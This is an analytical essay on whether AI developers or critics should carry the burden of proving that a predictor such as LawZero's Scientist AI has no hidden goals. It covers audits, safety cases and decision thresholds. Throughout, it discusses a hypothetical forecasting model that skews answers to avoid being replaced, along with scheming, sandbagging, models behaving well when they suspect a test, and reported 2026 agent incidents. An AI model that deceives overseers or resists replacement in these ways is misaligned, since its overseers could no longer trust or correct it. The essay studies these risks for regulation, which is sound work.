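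An appendix replaces the assumption of independence with a geometric argument. It represents a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for every question that anyone could ask. In the simplest case, the arrows in a band are equally likely to point in any direction, and causing the harm requires a good part of the arrow to lie along a few particular dimensions. In a space of a million dimensions, any 100 of them account on average for one ten-thousandth of the arrow's squared length. By the appendix's formula, the probability that they account for even 1 per cent is below 10^−7,800. But Bengio and colleagues concede that this advantage can collapse if the harmful errors lie along directions that barely affect the loss and that many networks share. The flattery mistake could well be such an error.

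In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio asked, "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" A typical random network is harmless because it can't do much, but that is little evidence about R_shell, the largest share of dangerous networks in any band of loss. The important bands are the ones with low loss, where trained predictors end up. Hardly any random network would land there, and one that did would be highly capable.

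C_bad could be large even though nobody rewards harm. Training relies on local information, such as which small changes to the weights reduce the loss fastest, and dangerous predictors might happen to share some feature that training favours. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would be a coincidence, since nothing in the objective directs training towards the harm. They suggest comparing predictors with about the same loss to see whether the dangerous ones can be identified by such features. If they can, C_bad may be large.

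### Proofs and assumptions

Bengio and colleagues use the words "theorem" and "proposition" only for what follows strictly from their definitions and requirements, so it is fairly easy to tell which of their main claims follow in this way.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The ideal posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, provided C_bad is finite |
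| Unjustified confidence becomes rare as computing power grows | Proved, provided the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask |
| R_shell is small for serious harms | Argued |
| C_bad is small | Argued |
| The network understands factual statements as intended, even in fields with few verified facts | Assumed, with informal support |
| A guardrail that used the ideal posterior would keep the total risk within the limit | Assumed |
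| Nobody has rigged the data or the prior to cause harm | Assumed |

Some of the proofs add little to their assumptions. For example, once we assume that the predictor converges to the posterior, we can show in only a couple of lines that it will rarely be confident where the posterior isn't.

The theorem depends on the assumption about the guardrail more than the table suggests. A guardrail that checks one answer at a time may pass a thousand answers that each add a little risk. If their total risk would be too high even with the ideal posterior, the predictors closest to the ideal are probably dangerous too. R_shell would then be close to one in the lowest band, and the theorem would offer no protection. The posterior may also fail to predict some hazards. The theorem measures danger by the posterior's predictions, so a hazard that the data never revealed doesn't make a predictor count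 as dangerous.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining claims would be hard to check. Nobody can directly compute either factor in practice, and it is difficult to certify from a predictor's answers that its training was consequence-invariant. They believe developers could build this property into the training objective, but a regulator would then presumably have to inspect the training itself.

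Bengio and colleagues propose an experiment that could refute their claim that R_shell is small. Researchers would train many predictors from different random starts, group them by loss, and attack those in each band to see whether any are dangerous. Finding many in one band would refute the claim, but finding none would not certify it. By the rule of three, even thousands of training runs without a dangerous predictor could not establish a probability nearly as small as they expect. Certification would need a structural argument or a reliable way to sample bands that random networks almost never reach. Bengio and colleagues suggest that methods from statistical physics might help with the sampling.

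The argument also deliberately excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, misuse of accurate answers, attacks through specially crafted questions, interactions between predictors, and agents built on top of a predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, accordingly describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

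Agents are probably the most important omission, because they are what most companies want to sell. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that one could build an agent by asking the predictor which action is most likely to achieve a user's goal safely, and that the same kind of mathematics should make that agent safe.

The theorem wouldn't settle the dispute over the forecasting model either. The critic there suspects that the model skews its forecasts when an honest answer would get it replaced. That might take only a handful of skewed answers. The argument would show only that goals requiring thousands of coordinated answers are rare, so the model could still have this one. Even if every assumption held, the theorem would show that certain named harms are unlikely to come from the predictor, not that the predictor has no goals.

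### Objections

AI safety researchers have long worried about *inner optimizers*, processes that form inside a network during training and pursue a goal other than the one developers trained the network for. Bengio and colleagues reply that an inner optimizer would either show up in the reasons the Explainer states, where auditors could see it, or skew many safety answers in a coordinated way, which they argue is rare.

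This reply partly assumes what is in dispute. Ten thousand coordinated errors are extremely improbable if each has a separate cause, but a single goal could produce all of them. The sparsity argument is therefore least secure in the case that worries critics. The penalty for such errors may also be slight. Developers must give safety questions some minimum weight in training, but if that weight is 1 per cent and the predictor skews its answer to one safety question in 1,000, the skewed answers affect only one part in 100,000 of the training score.

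A related problem is *eliciting latent knowledge*, or getting a model to report what it has worked out internally instead of what a person would say. The Scientist AI has to reason in plain-language statements that users can query, and training penalises it for assigning them inconsistent probabilities. Bengio and colleagues accept that this is only a partial solution, since the network may hold beliefs that it never puts into words. In the 2025 talk, Bengio argued that this is enough for safety. The system might not report everything it has worked out, but with enough data and computing power, users could trust its confident statements, and a cautious guardrail would block any action whose safety was uncertain.

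That holds only if the internal statements keep their meaning. When an audience member asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named the risk that this meaning drifts. Wiblin raised a similar doubt, that a network might learn what counts as true from mathematics and science but fail to apply the idea to psychology. Bengio answered that such a failure would show up as uncertainty, which would be fairly safe. But if the meaning of "harmful" had drifted, the predictor could be confidently wrong about harm, and only experiments can show which failure is more likely.

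Rubi and Johannes argue on the Alignment Forum that training on historical data can't determine how an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, will behave when its answers affect outcomes. The data include no cases in which the oracle's own answer changed the outcome, so a network that ignores such effects and one that exploits them could fit the data equally well. Rubi and Johannes conclude that an oracle that ignores its own influence would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and that researchers don't yet know how to make it more likely.

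Bengio and colleagues' answer is to train the predictor on questions that specify which forecast will be published. For example, publishing a 5 per cent chance of a bank's collapse might calm depositors and prove accurate, while publishing 60 per cent might start a run and also prove accurate. The predictor would report the consequences of publishing each forecast, and the scaffold would choose between them using criteria that auditors can read. This is an improvement because it moves the choice from the weights into code that people can inspect. But it still depends on the trained network answering such questions honestly when the forecasts are real.

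Consequence-invariance doesn't guarantee that. Roughly, a predictor has this property if it treats two futures alike whenever the past and the prior give no reason to distinguish them. In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. The property rules out a predictor that always steers the marker to a point five steps to the right, because the predictor would have to treat the point five steps to the left the same way. But it allows a predictor that always steers the marker back to the middle, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this limitation themselves. It seems relevant to Rubi and Johannes's main fear, that an oracle would make the world more predictable, because an oracle could pursue that aim without favouring any outcome over its mirror image.

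*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the earlier proposal and doesn't discuss the theorem. It points out that a system asked how to cure cancer might describe a plan that includes building an agent. A predictor with no goals could do this, so the objection applies more to relying on the non-agentic claim for safety than to the claim itself. The post also questions whether a network can learn what causes what without running experiments or starting from causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, since causes generally precede effects and people usually describe causes correctly. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio argues that a predictor could estimate which experiment would be most informative and an agent built on it could then choose what to run. But if predictors need agents to stay competitive, few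 companies are likely to sell a predictor alone.

### No trained predictor yet

The one experiment listed on LawZero's *Research* page used ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Researchers disturbed the models' internal activity during one sentence, and the models could detect which sentence it was, often perfectly. The researchers discuss whether a model could use such a signal to tell that it is in training, which would matter for audits, but the result is not evidence about a predictor built to LawZero's requirements. The list omits the July paper, so it is incomplete. But Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published on 10 November 2026, also describes the system as still being built.

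In April, Bengio described two kinds of experiment that LawZero wanted to run. One is to train small predictors from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion weights, and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. The other is to *fine-tune* (further train) a larger existing model with the Scientist AI's data and objective. If the method works, measured deception should fall as fine-tuning continues. LawZero also wants to show that the model loses no ability, but it has already found that most of the open models it tried scored worse on standard tests after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their makers had tailored them to those tests.

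The theorem applies only to predictors trained from scratch. Bengio said that a fine-tuned model would lose the mathematical guarantee but would probably be fine anyway. He may be right that it would be fine, but the theorem doesn't support that claim. Bengio also expected a full-scale model trained from scratch to cost billions of dollars, and LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy. The first predictor of this kind to reach the market may therefore be a fine-tuned one, which the theorem would not cover even if the seller cited it.

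LawZero has met the burden of production for its design. It has given regulators a precise argument that a safe, non-agentic predictor is possible in principle, and has stated its assumptions clearly enough for others to challenge them. It hasn't met the burden of persuasion, even by a preponderance of the evidence, because nobody can yet say whether C_bad × R_shell is one in a billion or close to 1. A firm that sought an exemption for its own predictor by citing only the paper would probably fail to meet even the burden of production, because the paper contains no evidence about that firm's model. The firm would at least have to produce records showing that its training followed the requirements, and test results for the predictor it wants to sell.

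## Should developers or critics carry the burden?

On present evidence, a regulator can't establish whether a capable predictor has goals. The side that bears the burden of persuasion will therefore lose, so it matters a good deal whether that side is the developer or the critic.

### What the developer knows, chose and wants

The usual argument for putting the burden on developers is that they hold the evidence. The forecasting firm has the weights, the training data, a record of what the training rewarded, and copies of the model saved during training, while the critic may have only a paid account.

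This advantage is limited because, although the firm knows how it trained the model, nobody can yet read the model's goals from its weights. The firm's advantage justifies making it hand over its records, but not ruling against it if those records don't settle the question. The US Supreme Court took a similar view of the employer's evidence in the overtime case. A regulator can also end the imbalance by ordering the firm to open its files.

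The firm also chose the design, and another design might have been easier to prove safe. It could have avoided rewarding the model for results, saved copies for auditors to compare, and planted known goals in spare copies to measure how often audits catch them. Some of these steps are impossible once training is over. A firm that bears the burden has a reason to take them in time, whereas a firm whose critics bear it benefits from a model that nobody can examine. This seems a better argument than the one about evidence, because it holds even if the firm knows no more about the model's goals than anyone else. It is weaker against a company that bought access to someone else's predictor and built a sales assistant around it, because that company chose the scaffold but not the training. The company could still refuse to buy from a developer that won't supply the records.

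The firm would also benefit from its claim, because it wants a release from duties that bind its competitors. The law commonly expects whoever wants an exception to show that it applies, as the employer had to in the overtime case. But this reasoning depends on how the legislature drafted the law. If the rules on agents cover every capable AI system unless it qualifies for an exemption, the firm is asking for the exception and bears the burden. If they cover only systems that pursue goals, the regulator is trying to apply them to the firm, and the same reasoning gives the burden to the regulator. Legislators therefore can't use the argument from benefit to decide which of the two laws to write.

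### Affirmative safety and safety cases

Several proposals would put the burden on developers, though they concern dangerous AI systems in general, not claims that a system is non-agentic. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* the following year, argues that we can't consider the coming systems "safe unless proven unsafe". It argues that developers should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, because current tests easily miss problems and governments may not be able to build the expertise for reliable testing quickly.

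Both of these reasons concern the regulator's weakness, so they would still apply if the regulator had full access to the model. They also apply to Bengio's own LawZero.

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, proposed a procedure for applying the principle. A regulator lists the risks and sets a limit for each, and the developer must show that each risk is below its limit. Their illustrative limit for the risk of AI systems escaping human control is 1 in 100,000. They accept evidence about the model's behaviour, internal workings and training.

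One of their suggested tests suits the forecasting dispute well. Researchers train one model to follow instructions and another to follow them only when it infers that somebody is paying attention. The developer then has to tell the two apart on questions they answer identically, using only its tools for reading the models' internals. A harder version uses 100 models, an unknown number of them deceptive. The forecasting firm could take the same test with honest predictors and predictors trained to skew certain forecasts. Its score would be a rough estimate of its audit's sensitivity.

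In *Taking control*, a report addressed to the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Miotti (2025) criticises the voluntary "responsible scaling" policies that some companies had adopted. Under these policies, a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities and carries on unless it finds some. Miotti argues that this reverses the normal burden in high-risk industries, because auditors have to demonstrate danger before anything changes. The same could happen with an exemption for non-agentic systems. If a firm keeps its exemption until an audit finds a goal in the system, the critic bears the burden in practice, even if the statute says that the developer must prove its claim.

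A safety case can use the same test results without reversing the burden. As Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, the starting assumption is that the system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. The developer has to explain why passing the tests makes the risk acceptable, and in what setting that explanation holds, rather than just list the tests the system passed. The forecasting firm has such a list but no argument that its tests would have found a goal if there had been one.

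*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the possible arguments for an AI system's safety with reasons to believe a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), be in jail (control), or not be someone who steals (trustworthiness). If none of these arguments is available, the head of the security service may vouch for the diamond's safety, as a trusted AI adviser might one day vouch for another system. A claim that a system is non-agentic is closest to the trustworthiness argument, because it relies on what the system is disposed to do rather than on external controls or a lack of ability.

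Clymer and colleagues think the main arguments for trusting advanced systems will probably require fundamental research advances. It is much easier today to argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, but that argument stops working as systems become more capable. Developers therefore have the least developed methods of proof for highly capable systems, where a non-agentic claim would be most valuable.

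Since 2024, companies have voluntarily moved part of the way towards these proposals. Buhl and colleagues reported that sixteen companies had promised to publish safety frameworks and four had done so. But a framework is a company's general policy for managing risk, and the company can follow it without arguing that a particular system is safe. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommended affirmative safety to governments and developers as a way to get companies to respect risk limits.

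American legislators began with a milder approach, transparency laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* reports that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defended starting with such laws because they would produce the evidence for stricter rules later, while overly prescriptive rules might turn into "safety theater". Transformer argued that this was too slow, given Amodei's own estimate that powerful AI was one or two years away. In legal terms, a transparency rule resembles a burden of production without a burden of persuasion. The developer must disclose certain information but doesn't have to convince anyone before going ahead.

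### Suspicions that no test could remove

The case for placing the burden on critics starts from the objection that some critics dismiss any clean test result. Suppose a developer runs every test a critic asks for and finds nothing, and the critic replies that a clever model would have hidden its goal. The critic expects a clean result whether or not the goal is there, which in effect gives every test a Bayes factor of 1, so no further test can help.

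*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes this complaint about a much broader argument, that AI systems built by today's methods will end up with alien preferences and kill everyone. It objects that the argument contains no theory that data could refute. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, objects at an earlier stage, arguing that a hypothesis deserves serious attention only after good evidence or arguments have singled it out, and that those for deceptive AI are flimsy.

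The complaint is fair against a critic who can't name any result that would change their mind. But one of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs did behave well because it suspected a test, so this possibility is no longer speculation. The suspicion is also testable. A critic could, for example, agree to accept a clean result from an audit that catches 95 per cent of similar goals planted in copies of the model. The firm would then have a specific standard to meet. If the critic can't offer such a standard, the regulator has little reason to let the suspicion delay an application.

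### Burdens that nobody can meet

Requiring developers to prove that a network has no goals would currently amount to a ban, because nobody can meet that burden. If a regulator starts with a 30 per cent probability of a hidden goal and wants to bring it below 1 in 100,000, the firm would need eight clean results in a row from audits that detect a hidden goal 75 per cent of the time and have a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. The audits' errors would also have to be independent, which is unlikely.

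Wasil and colleagues set their limit for catastrophes, so a firm could meet it without showing that its system has no goals, for instance by showing that any goal it had could do little damage. But they wrote in 2024 that research on networks' internal mechanisms hadn't yet produced anything that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Auditors have since used tools from this research to help find goals deliberately planted in models, though not reliably enough to change that conclusion.

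The strength of this objection depends on what happens to a firm that can't prove its predictor has no goals. If the firm needs that proof before it can sell the predictor, an impossible standard of proof amounts to a ban, and whether a ban could be justified depends on how bad a mistake would be. But if the proof is only needed for an exemption from the rules on agents, a firm that fails can still sell its model by following those rules, as its competitors do. The rules may fit a forecasting model badly, and complying may cost money, but the firm is no worse off than if the exemption didn't exist.

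The firm can also lighten its burden by claiming less. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues point out that it is easier to show that a system is safe when its capabilities are limited. The firm could therefore rely on its product's restrictions, or make a narrower claim about its forecasts, instead of trying to prove that the product has no goals.

An exemption that nobody can win gives companies less reason to build predictors. If predictors are safer than agents, regulators should want companies to build them, and lighter rules are one of the few rewards available. A company that knows it will face the agent rules either way might as well build an agent, which it can probably sell for more. This is a good reason to set a standard that an unusually careful developer could meet, but not to make critics prove that a system is agentic.

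### The cost to small developers

A heavy burden of proof also favours large firms, because an audit costs a small firm about as much as a large one. The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) addresses this by proposing stricter requirements for more capable systems. The developer of a highly advanced general-purpose system would have to prove that the system is safe, secure and of net public benefit, or the regulator would forbid its release. Less capable systems would face fewer requirements. The Institute reasons that small developers can't afford to train the most powerful systems anyway.

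This answer seems to hold for full-scale predictors, since an organisation that could afford to train one could presumably afford the audits. It works less well for a start-up that buys access to a predictor and can't pay for an investigation of the network. But the network's developer could commission that investigation once and share the results with all its customers, so the start-up would only have to account for its own scaffold and product.

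In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise a broader doubt about restrictive policy. They consider AI transformative but expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They would therefore spread effort across many defences, including model alignment, and put much more of it into making society resilient. They also warn against preserving the status quo for its own sake, as when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

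If the forecasting firm's customers can download an equally capable agent, keeping its unproven predictor off the market protects nobody and may push them towards the riskier product. That is a strong argument against a ban but a weaker one for an easy exemption, because the wide availability of agents is no evidence that the firm's model isn't one. A resilient society would presumably also want to know which systems pursue goals, and a register wouldn't help much if any firm could leave it just by denying that its model has goals.

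*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, criticises the tendency to treat AI as something like a separate species. The two sides in the forecasting dispute could agree that AI is a normal technology and still disagree about what this network learned in training, so the essay's view may not justify treating every AI system as a tool until someone shows otherwise.

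### Is "no goals" the simpler explanation?

Those who think critics should carry the burden can also argue from parsimony. The hypothesis that a model only predicts is simpler than the hypothesis that it predicts and also has hidden goals, so on this view we should accept the simpler one until there is strong enough evidence against it.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) presents a way to make such comparisons. A system can be described as a device, by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, or as an agent, by what it is trying to achieve. An observer starts with even odds between the two, calculates how probable each kind of description makes the observed behaviour, and applies Bayes' rule. The paper tests this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The odds favoured the device description by more than 100 million to one when the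 triangle moved in circles, and the agent description by more than 900 to one when it went straight to the magenta balloon.

Describing a system by its goals is sometimes simpler than describing it without them. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which can play well by reacting to the board without searching ahead. Its mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" takes one line.

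Another of their examples shows that the same moves can favor either description, depending on what the observer assumes about agents. The triangle heads for one balloon, then turns away and goes to another. If the observer assumes that an agent sticks to one goal, the odds favor the device description by about a trillion to one. They favor the agent description by about 700 trillion to one if the observer allows for agents that occasionally switch goals. The even starting odds are also a convention. Orseau and colleagues note that, under one way of weighing descriptions, everything might look like an agent, and they suggest penalizing goals to compensate.

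Parsimony gives the forecasting firm some support. If the model's forecasts have been accurate wherever anyone has checked, "it reports the probabilities" and "it reports the probabilities unless an honest answer would get it replaced" fit the record equally well, but the second takes longer to state. In one scheme that Orseau and colleagues discuss, each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's starting probability. A hypothesis whose exception took 10 extra bits to describe would start about a thousand times less likely than plain honesty, and one whose exception took 20 would start about a million times less likely. But nobody knows how many bits the exception would take in a network that already represents firms, replacement and self-preservation in detail. Simplicity is therefore a reason to ask the critic for some evidence, but the regulator can't get a starting estimate from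 it.

### Counting the possible goals

Critics have their own argument for a default, based on *scheming*, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue others later. They argue that training is more likely to produce a schemer because many different goals would give a system a reason to scheme, while only a few specific ones would make it honestly do what its developers want.

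Belrose and Pope (2024) reply, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything general. Their example is a network that learns four-digit addition from 992 worked problems. Almost all of the about 10^430,000,000 ways to answer the remaining problems are wrong. Such networks do learn to add, so training evidently doesn't pick at random from everything that fits the data.

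Commenters on the essay replied that the argument should count networks instead of tables of answers. Many more networks compute a simple rule than a complicated one, so anyone counting networks should expect a network to learn addition. One commenter added that goals differ from sums because a highly capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, so training could not weed out bad goals.

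Belrose and Pope seem right that a bare count of goals shows nothing. But their estimate that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less needs more support than they give it, because refuting an argument for a high probability doesn't establish a low one. They briefly offer positive reasons, for instance that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, while a schemer would have to switch its behaviour on a subtle cue. They also concede that it is still an open question which patterns of behaviour carry over to unfamiliar situations.

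Their objection also applies to optimists, because LawZero's claim that dangerous predictors are rare is a counting argument too. The objection doesn't defeat LawZero's theorem, which counts networks and allows for the effect of training, but the rarity is reassuring only if C_bad is small.

Belrose and Pope describe an experiment that gives LawZero some encouragement. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found networks that did almost perfectly on their training data but no better than chance on new data. These networks were close to the good ones that ordinary training finds, but the researchers had to reward failure explicitly to reach them. Perhaps training also avoids dangerous predictors if nothing rewards them. The comparison is imperfect because those networks failed on new questions in general, whereas a predictor with a hidden goal might differ from an honest one on only a few.

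### What to expect from each way of training

Setting the default by training method makes more sense than setting one default for all AI systems. Belrose and Pope suggest how to do this. They hold that talk of an AI system's goals is a way of describing patterns in its behaviour, and that people can predict those patterns from what the training data illustrate. LawZero is far more worried about AI than they are, but its account of implicit agency also starts from how developers train a model.

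If a developer rewarded its model for achieving results over many steps, the training selected for goal-directed behaviour. A regulator should expect to find it, and the developer will need strong evidence to show otherwise. A model trained only to imitate human text is harder to judge. It learned from text written by people pursuing goals, but it was never rewarded for achieving goals itself, and some researchers who take scheming seriously think it is unlikely in such models. The regulator should assign a lower initial probability of hidden goals to a predictor trained from scratch to LawZero's requirements than to either of these, though only theory supports this. If a developer makes a predictor by fine-tuning an existing chat model, the regulator should start from the estimate for the chat model, because fine-tuning may not have removed any hidden goals it had.

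The details of the training data matter too. In a well-known experiment that commenters on the essay discuss, a program was trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin in about 2% of the training levels fixed this. A developer that can show such variety in its training data has a better argument than one that reports only how many questions the model answered.

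The incidents of 2026 should affect these estimates less than people often suppose. The OpenAI systems that attacked Hugging Face were designed as agents, as was the Alibaba system that mined cryptocurrency earlier. Both incidents would have been about equally likely whether or not pure predictors tend to develop goals, so they barely change the odds that a pure predictor will develop them. The lack of incidents involving pure predictors shouldn't reassure their developers either, because hardly any such systems exist.

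The incidents matter more for products built on predictors. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues recall that developers quickly adapted GPT-4, which wasn't autonomous, to browse the web and to design and run chemistry experiments. Once someone has adapted a predictor in this way, the record of agents becomes relevant whatever the network's weights contain.

A favourable training method lowers the regulator's starting estimate of how likely the system is to be agentic, but it doesn't move the burden to the critic. If the developer of a predictor trained from scratch could prove how it trained the network, it would need less additional evidence than the developer of a fine-tuned chat model. The developer holds the records that prove this.

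### Critics without access

Suppose the legislature gives the burden to the critic. The critic must show that the forecasting model has a goal, but can only ask it questions through an ordinary account. The auditing games suggest that the critic would usually fail. Ordinary chat was enough only about a third of the time in *AuditBench*, and several other methods relied on the model's internals, its training data or permission to retrain it.

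A critic without such access would lose nearly every case, including those in which the model did have a goal. That is as unfair as demanding an impossible proof from the developer, and the public would bear the consequences. Critics' silence is then weak evidence that a model has no goal, as is a clean result from an insensitive audit, because either would be likely even if the model had one.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want regulators to require developers to give outside auditors on-site access from the start of a model's development. Auditors could examine the model's weights and internal activity, which is called *white-box* access, and could also fine-tune the model. They propose this mainly for finding dangerous capabilities, but the auditing games suggest that auditors need the same access to search for hidden goals. Developers may reasonably fear that their weights will leak.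 Having auditors work on the developer's premises reduces that risk, and so would government accreditation of auditors, which the Future of Life Institute recommends.

Access is of little use to critics who can't pay for the work. Clymer and colleagues propose that independent experts write a *risk case*, an argument that the system is dangerous, for the regulator to review alongside the developer's safety case. They want regulators to fund these experts so that the risk case gets at least as much expert effort as the safety case. They propose this partly because safety cases can leave out important dangers without reviewers noticing. Charles Haddon-Cave raised the same concern after investigating the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the related criticism that safety cases create false assurance. They add that practitioners mostly consider safety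 cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way.

If a developer refuses access, the regulator can reasonably reject the application without asking critics to prove that the system is agentic, since the refusal prevents them from doing so. If the developer grants access, critics can no longer blame a lack of it for their failure to find evidence of agency, and a careful search that finds none should count in the developer's favour.

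Many cases would remain undecided even then, since auditors in the sandbagging game could retrain the models and still misjudged most of them. When both sides have examined the same weights and records and still disagree, neither can accuse the other of hiding evidence. The regulator then has to consider which mistake would do more harm.

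## How should the cost of error set the default and the standard of proof?

A regulator who can't tell whether the forecasting model has goals can make two mistakes. The regulator can exempt a model that has goals, which then operates free of the rules for agents, or refuse to exempt a model that has none, which then has to follow those rules needlessly. The second mistake costs the firm money and may deprive some customers of a useful product.

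Let *p* be the probability that the model has hidden goals, *L* the loss from a wrong exemption, and *B* the benefit lost through a wrong refusal. Exempting the model has an expected cost of *pL*, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. Exempting is cheaper when *pL* < (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*)

The clean result from the stronger audit left *p* at about 0.10. If a wrong exemption is 4 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold is 0.20 and the firm gets its exemption. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.001 and the same evidence is far from sufficient.

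| *L* as a multiple of *B* | Exempt if *p* is below | After a clean result from the stronger audit (*p* = 10%) | After a clean result from the weaker audit (*p* = 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Exempt | Exempt |
| 4 | 20% | Exempt | Refuse |
| 99 | 1% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 999 | 0.1% | Refuse | Refuse |

This also gives the standard of proof. When *L* is 4 times *B*, the firm has to show that its model is at least 80 per cent likely to have no goals, and when *L* is 999 times *B*, 99.9 per cent. A preponderance of the evidence is the right standard only if the two mistakes are equally bad. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, quotes several American authorities who defend it for civil cases on that ground. Legislators who leave the standard unstated, as Congress did in the overtime law, may therefore treat the two mistakes as equally bad without meaning to.

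Kaplow compares this with medicine. Surgeons weigh how much an operation would help patients who have the disease against how much it would harm those who don't need it, rather than operating whenever disease is more likely than not, for every disease and operation. Kaplow also points out that high stakes alone don't justify a strict standard, because multiplying the consequences on both sides by the same number doesn't change the balance. If the forecasting model could prevent bank failures, a wrong refusal would also do serious harm.

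The default depends on the regulator's starting estimate of the probability that the model is agentic, and on the threshold below which the regulator should exempt it. If the starting estimate is 30 per cent, a regulator who thinks a wrong exemption and a wrong refusal are equally bad should exempt the model without an audit. A regulator who thinks a wrong exemption is 4 times as bad should refuse until the evidence brings the estimate below 20 per cent.

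*L* is easy to exaggerate, because most hidden goals might never do serious harm and a refused model can still go on sale under the agent rules. *L* should therefore count only the harm that those rules would have prevented. Suppose a hidden goal has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster 10,000 times as harmful as a wrong refusal. The expected harm is 100*B*. If the agent rules would prevent all of it, the threshold is about 1 per cent. If they would prevent only a tenth of it, *L* is 10*B* and the threshold rises to about 9 per cent. An exemption from a registration requirement should therefore require less proof than an exemption from rules that do more to prevent harm. The product also matters, because a hidden goal can do more damage in a model that moves money than in one that shows a number to an analyst.

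### What customers would use instead

Customers who can't get the forecasting model on good terms may turn to something else, and the likeliest substitute is an ordinary AI agent. Let *S* be the expected harm from whatever people use instead because of the refusal. Refusing the exemption now costs (1 − *p*)*B* + *S*, so the regulator should exempt the model if

*pL* < (1 − *p*)*B* + *S*

If *S* is 200 in the demanding case, where *B* = 1, *L* = 999 and *p* = 0.10, exempting the model has an expected cost of 99.9 and refusing the exemption has an expected cost of 200.9, so the exemption is now justified. Including *S* raises the general threshold, (*B* + *S*)/(*B* + *L*), from 0.001 to 0.201 without any new evidence about the model.

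This is a strong argument, and applicants will overuse it. If *S* were larger than *L*, the regulator should exempt even a model known to have goals. *S* should therefore include only customers who switch because of the refusal, and only the harm that the agents do despite the rules that apply to them. If those agents are on average as harmful as a wrongly exempted predictor, an *S* of 200 means that about a fifth of the customers switch. That is hard to believe if refusal only makes the forecasting model somewhat more expensive. If 2 per cent switch, *S* is about 20, the threshold is about 0.02, and one clean audit isn't enough to meet it.

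If ten firms each argue that denying them an exemption would only send customers to the other nine, a regulator that reviews applications one at a time may exempt all ten. A regulator that sets one standard for everyone needs to count only the substitutes it can't regulate, such as agents that people can download from abroad.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues from substitution on a much larger scale. He opposes a general pause in AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. But he also wants to slow the industry down through legislation and coordination with China. Both would reduce *S*, because a developer who holds back loses less to rivals when they hold back too.

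### Evidence, silence and incentives

The threshold does not account for the cost of evidence. Suppose *L* is 4 times *B* and the regulator starts with a 30 per cent estimate that the system is agentic. Without an audit, the regulator should refuse the exemption, with an expected loss of 0.7*B*. With the stronger audit, the regulator exempts the models that pass and refuses the rest, which reduces the expected loss to about 0.34*B*. The audit is worth buying if it costs less than about 0.36*B*. The weaker audit is worth nothing here, because even a clean result leaves the estimate at 25 per cent and the regulator would still refuse. If *L* is 999 times *B*, neither audit can change the decision on its own, so a law that required only one would waste the firm's money.

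Hay and Spier's *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* treats the cost of evidence as the main consideration. Their model rests on the observation that only the party with the burden has a reason to present evidence, and only when the evidence is in its favour. Applied to the forecasting dispute, their rule gives the burden of production to the critic if

*p* × (critic's cost of showing a goal) < (1 − *p*) × (firm's cost of showing there is none)

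With *p* at 0.30, the critic should bear the burden even if its evidence costs twice as much as the firm's, because in most cases there would be no goal to show and the critic would present nothing. If the critic's evidence costs ten times as much, which is plausible for a critic without access, the firm should bear the burden. A warning sign can also shift the burden to the firm. In Hay and Spier's example, an instrument left inside the patient is strong evidence that the surgeon was careless, unlike a failed operation alone. Forecasts that repeatedly err in the firm's favour would similarly raise *p* and strengthen the case for placing the burden on the firm.

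Their model assumes that both sides know what the evidence shows and that the evidence settles the matter. This is roughly true of a scaffold, whose code either can or can't send email, but not of a trained network. The model also minimizes only the cost of presenting evidence and leaves out the harm from wrong decisions.

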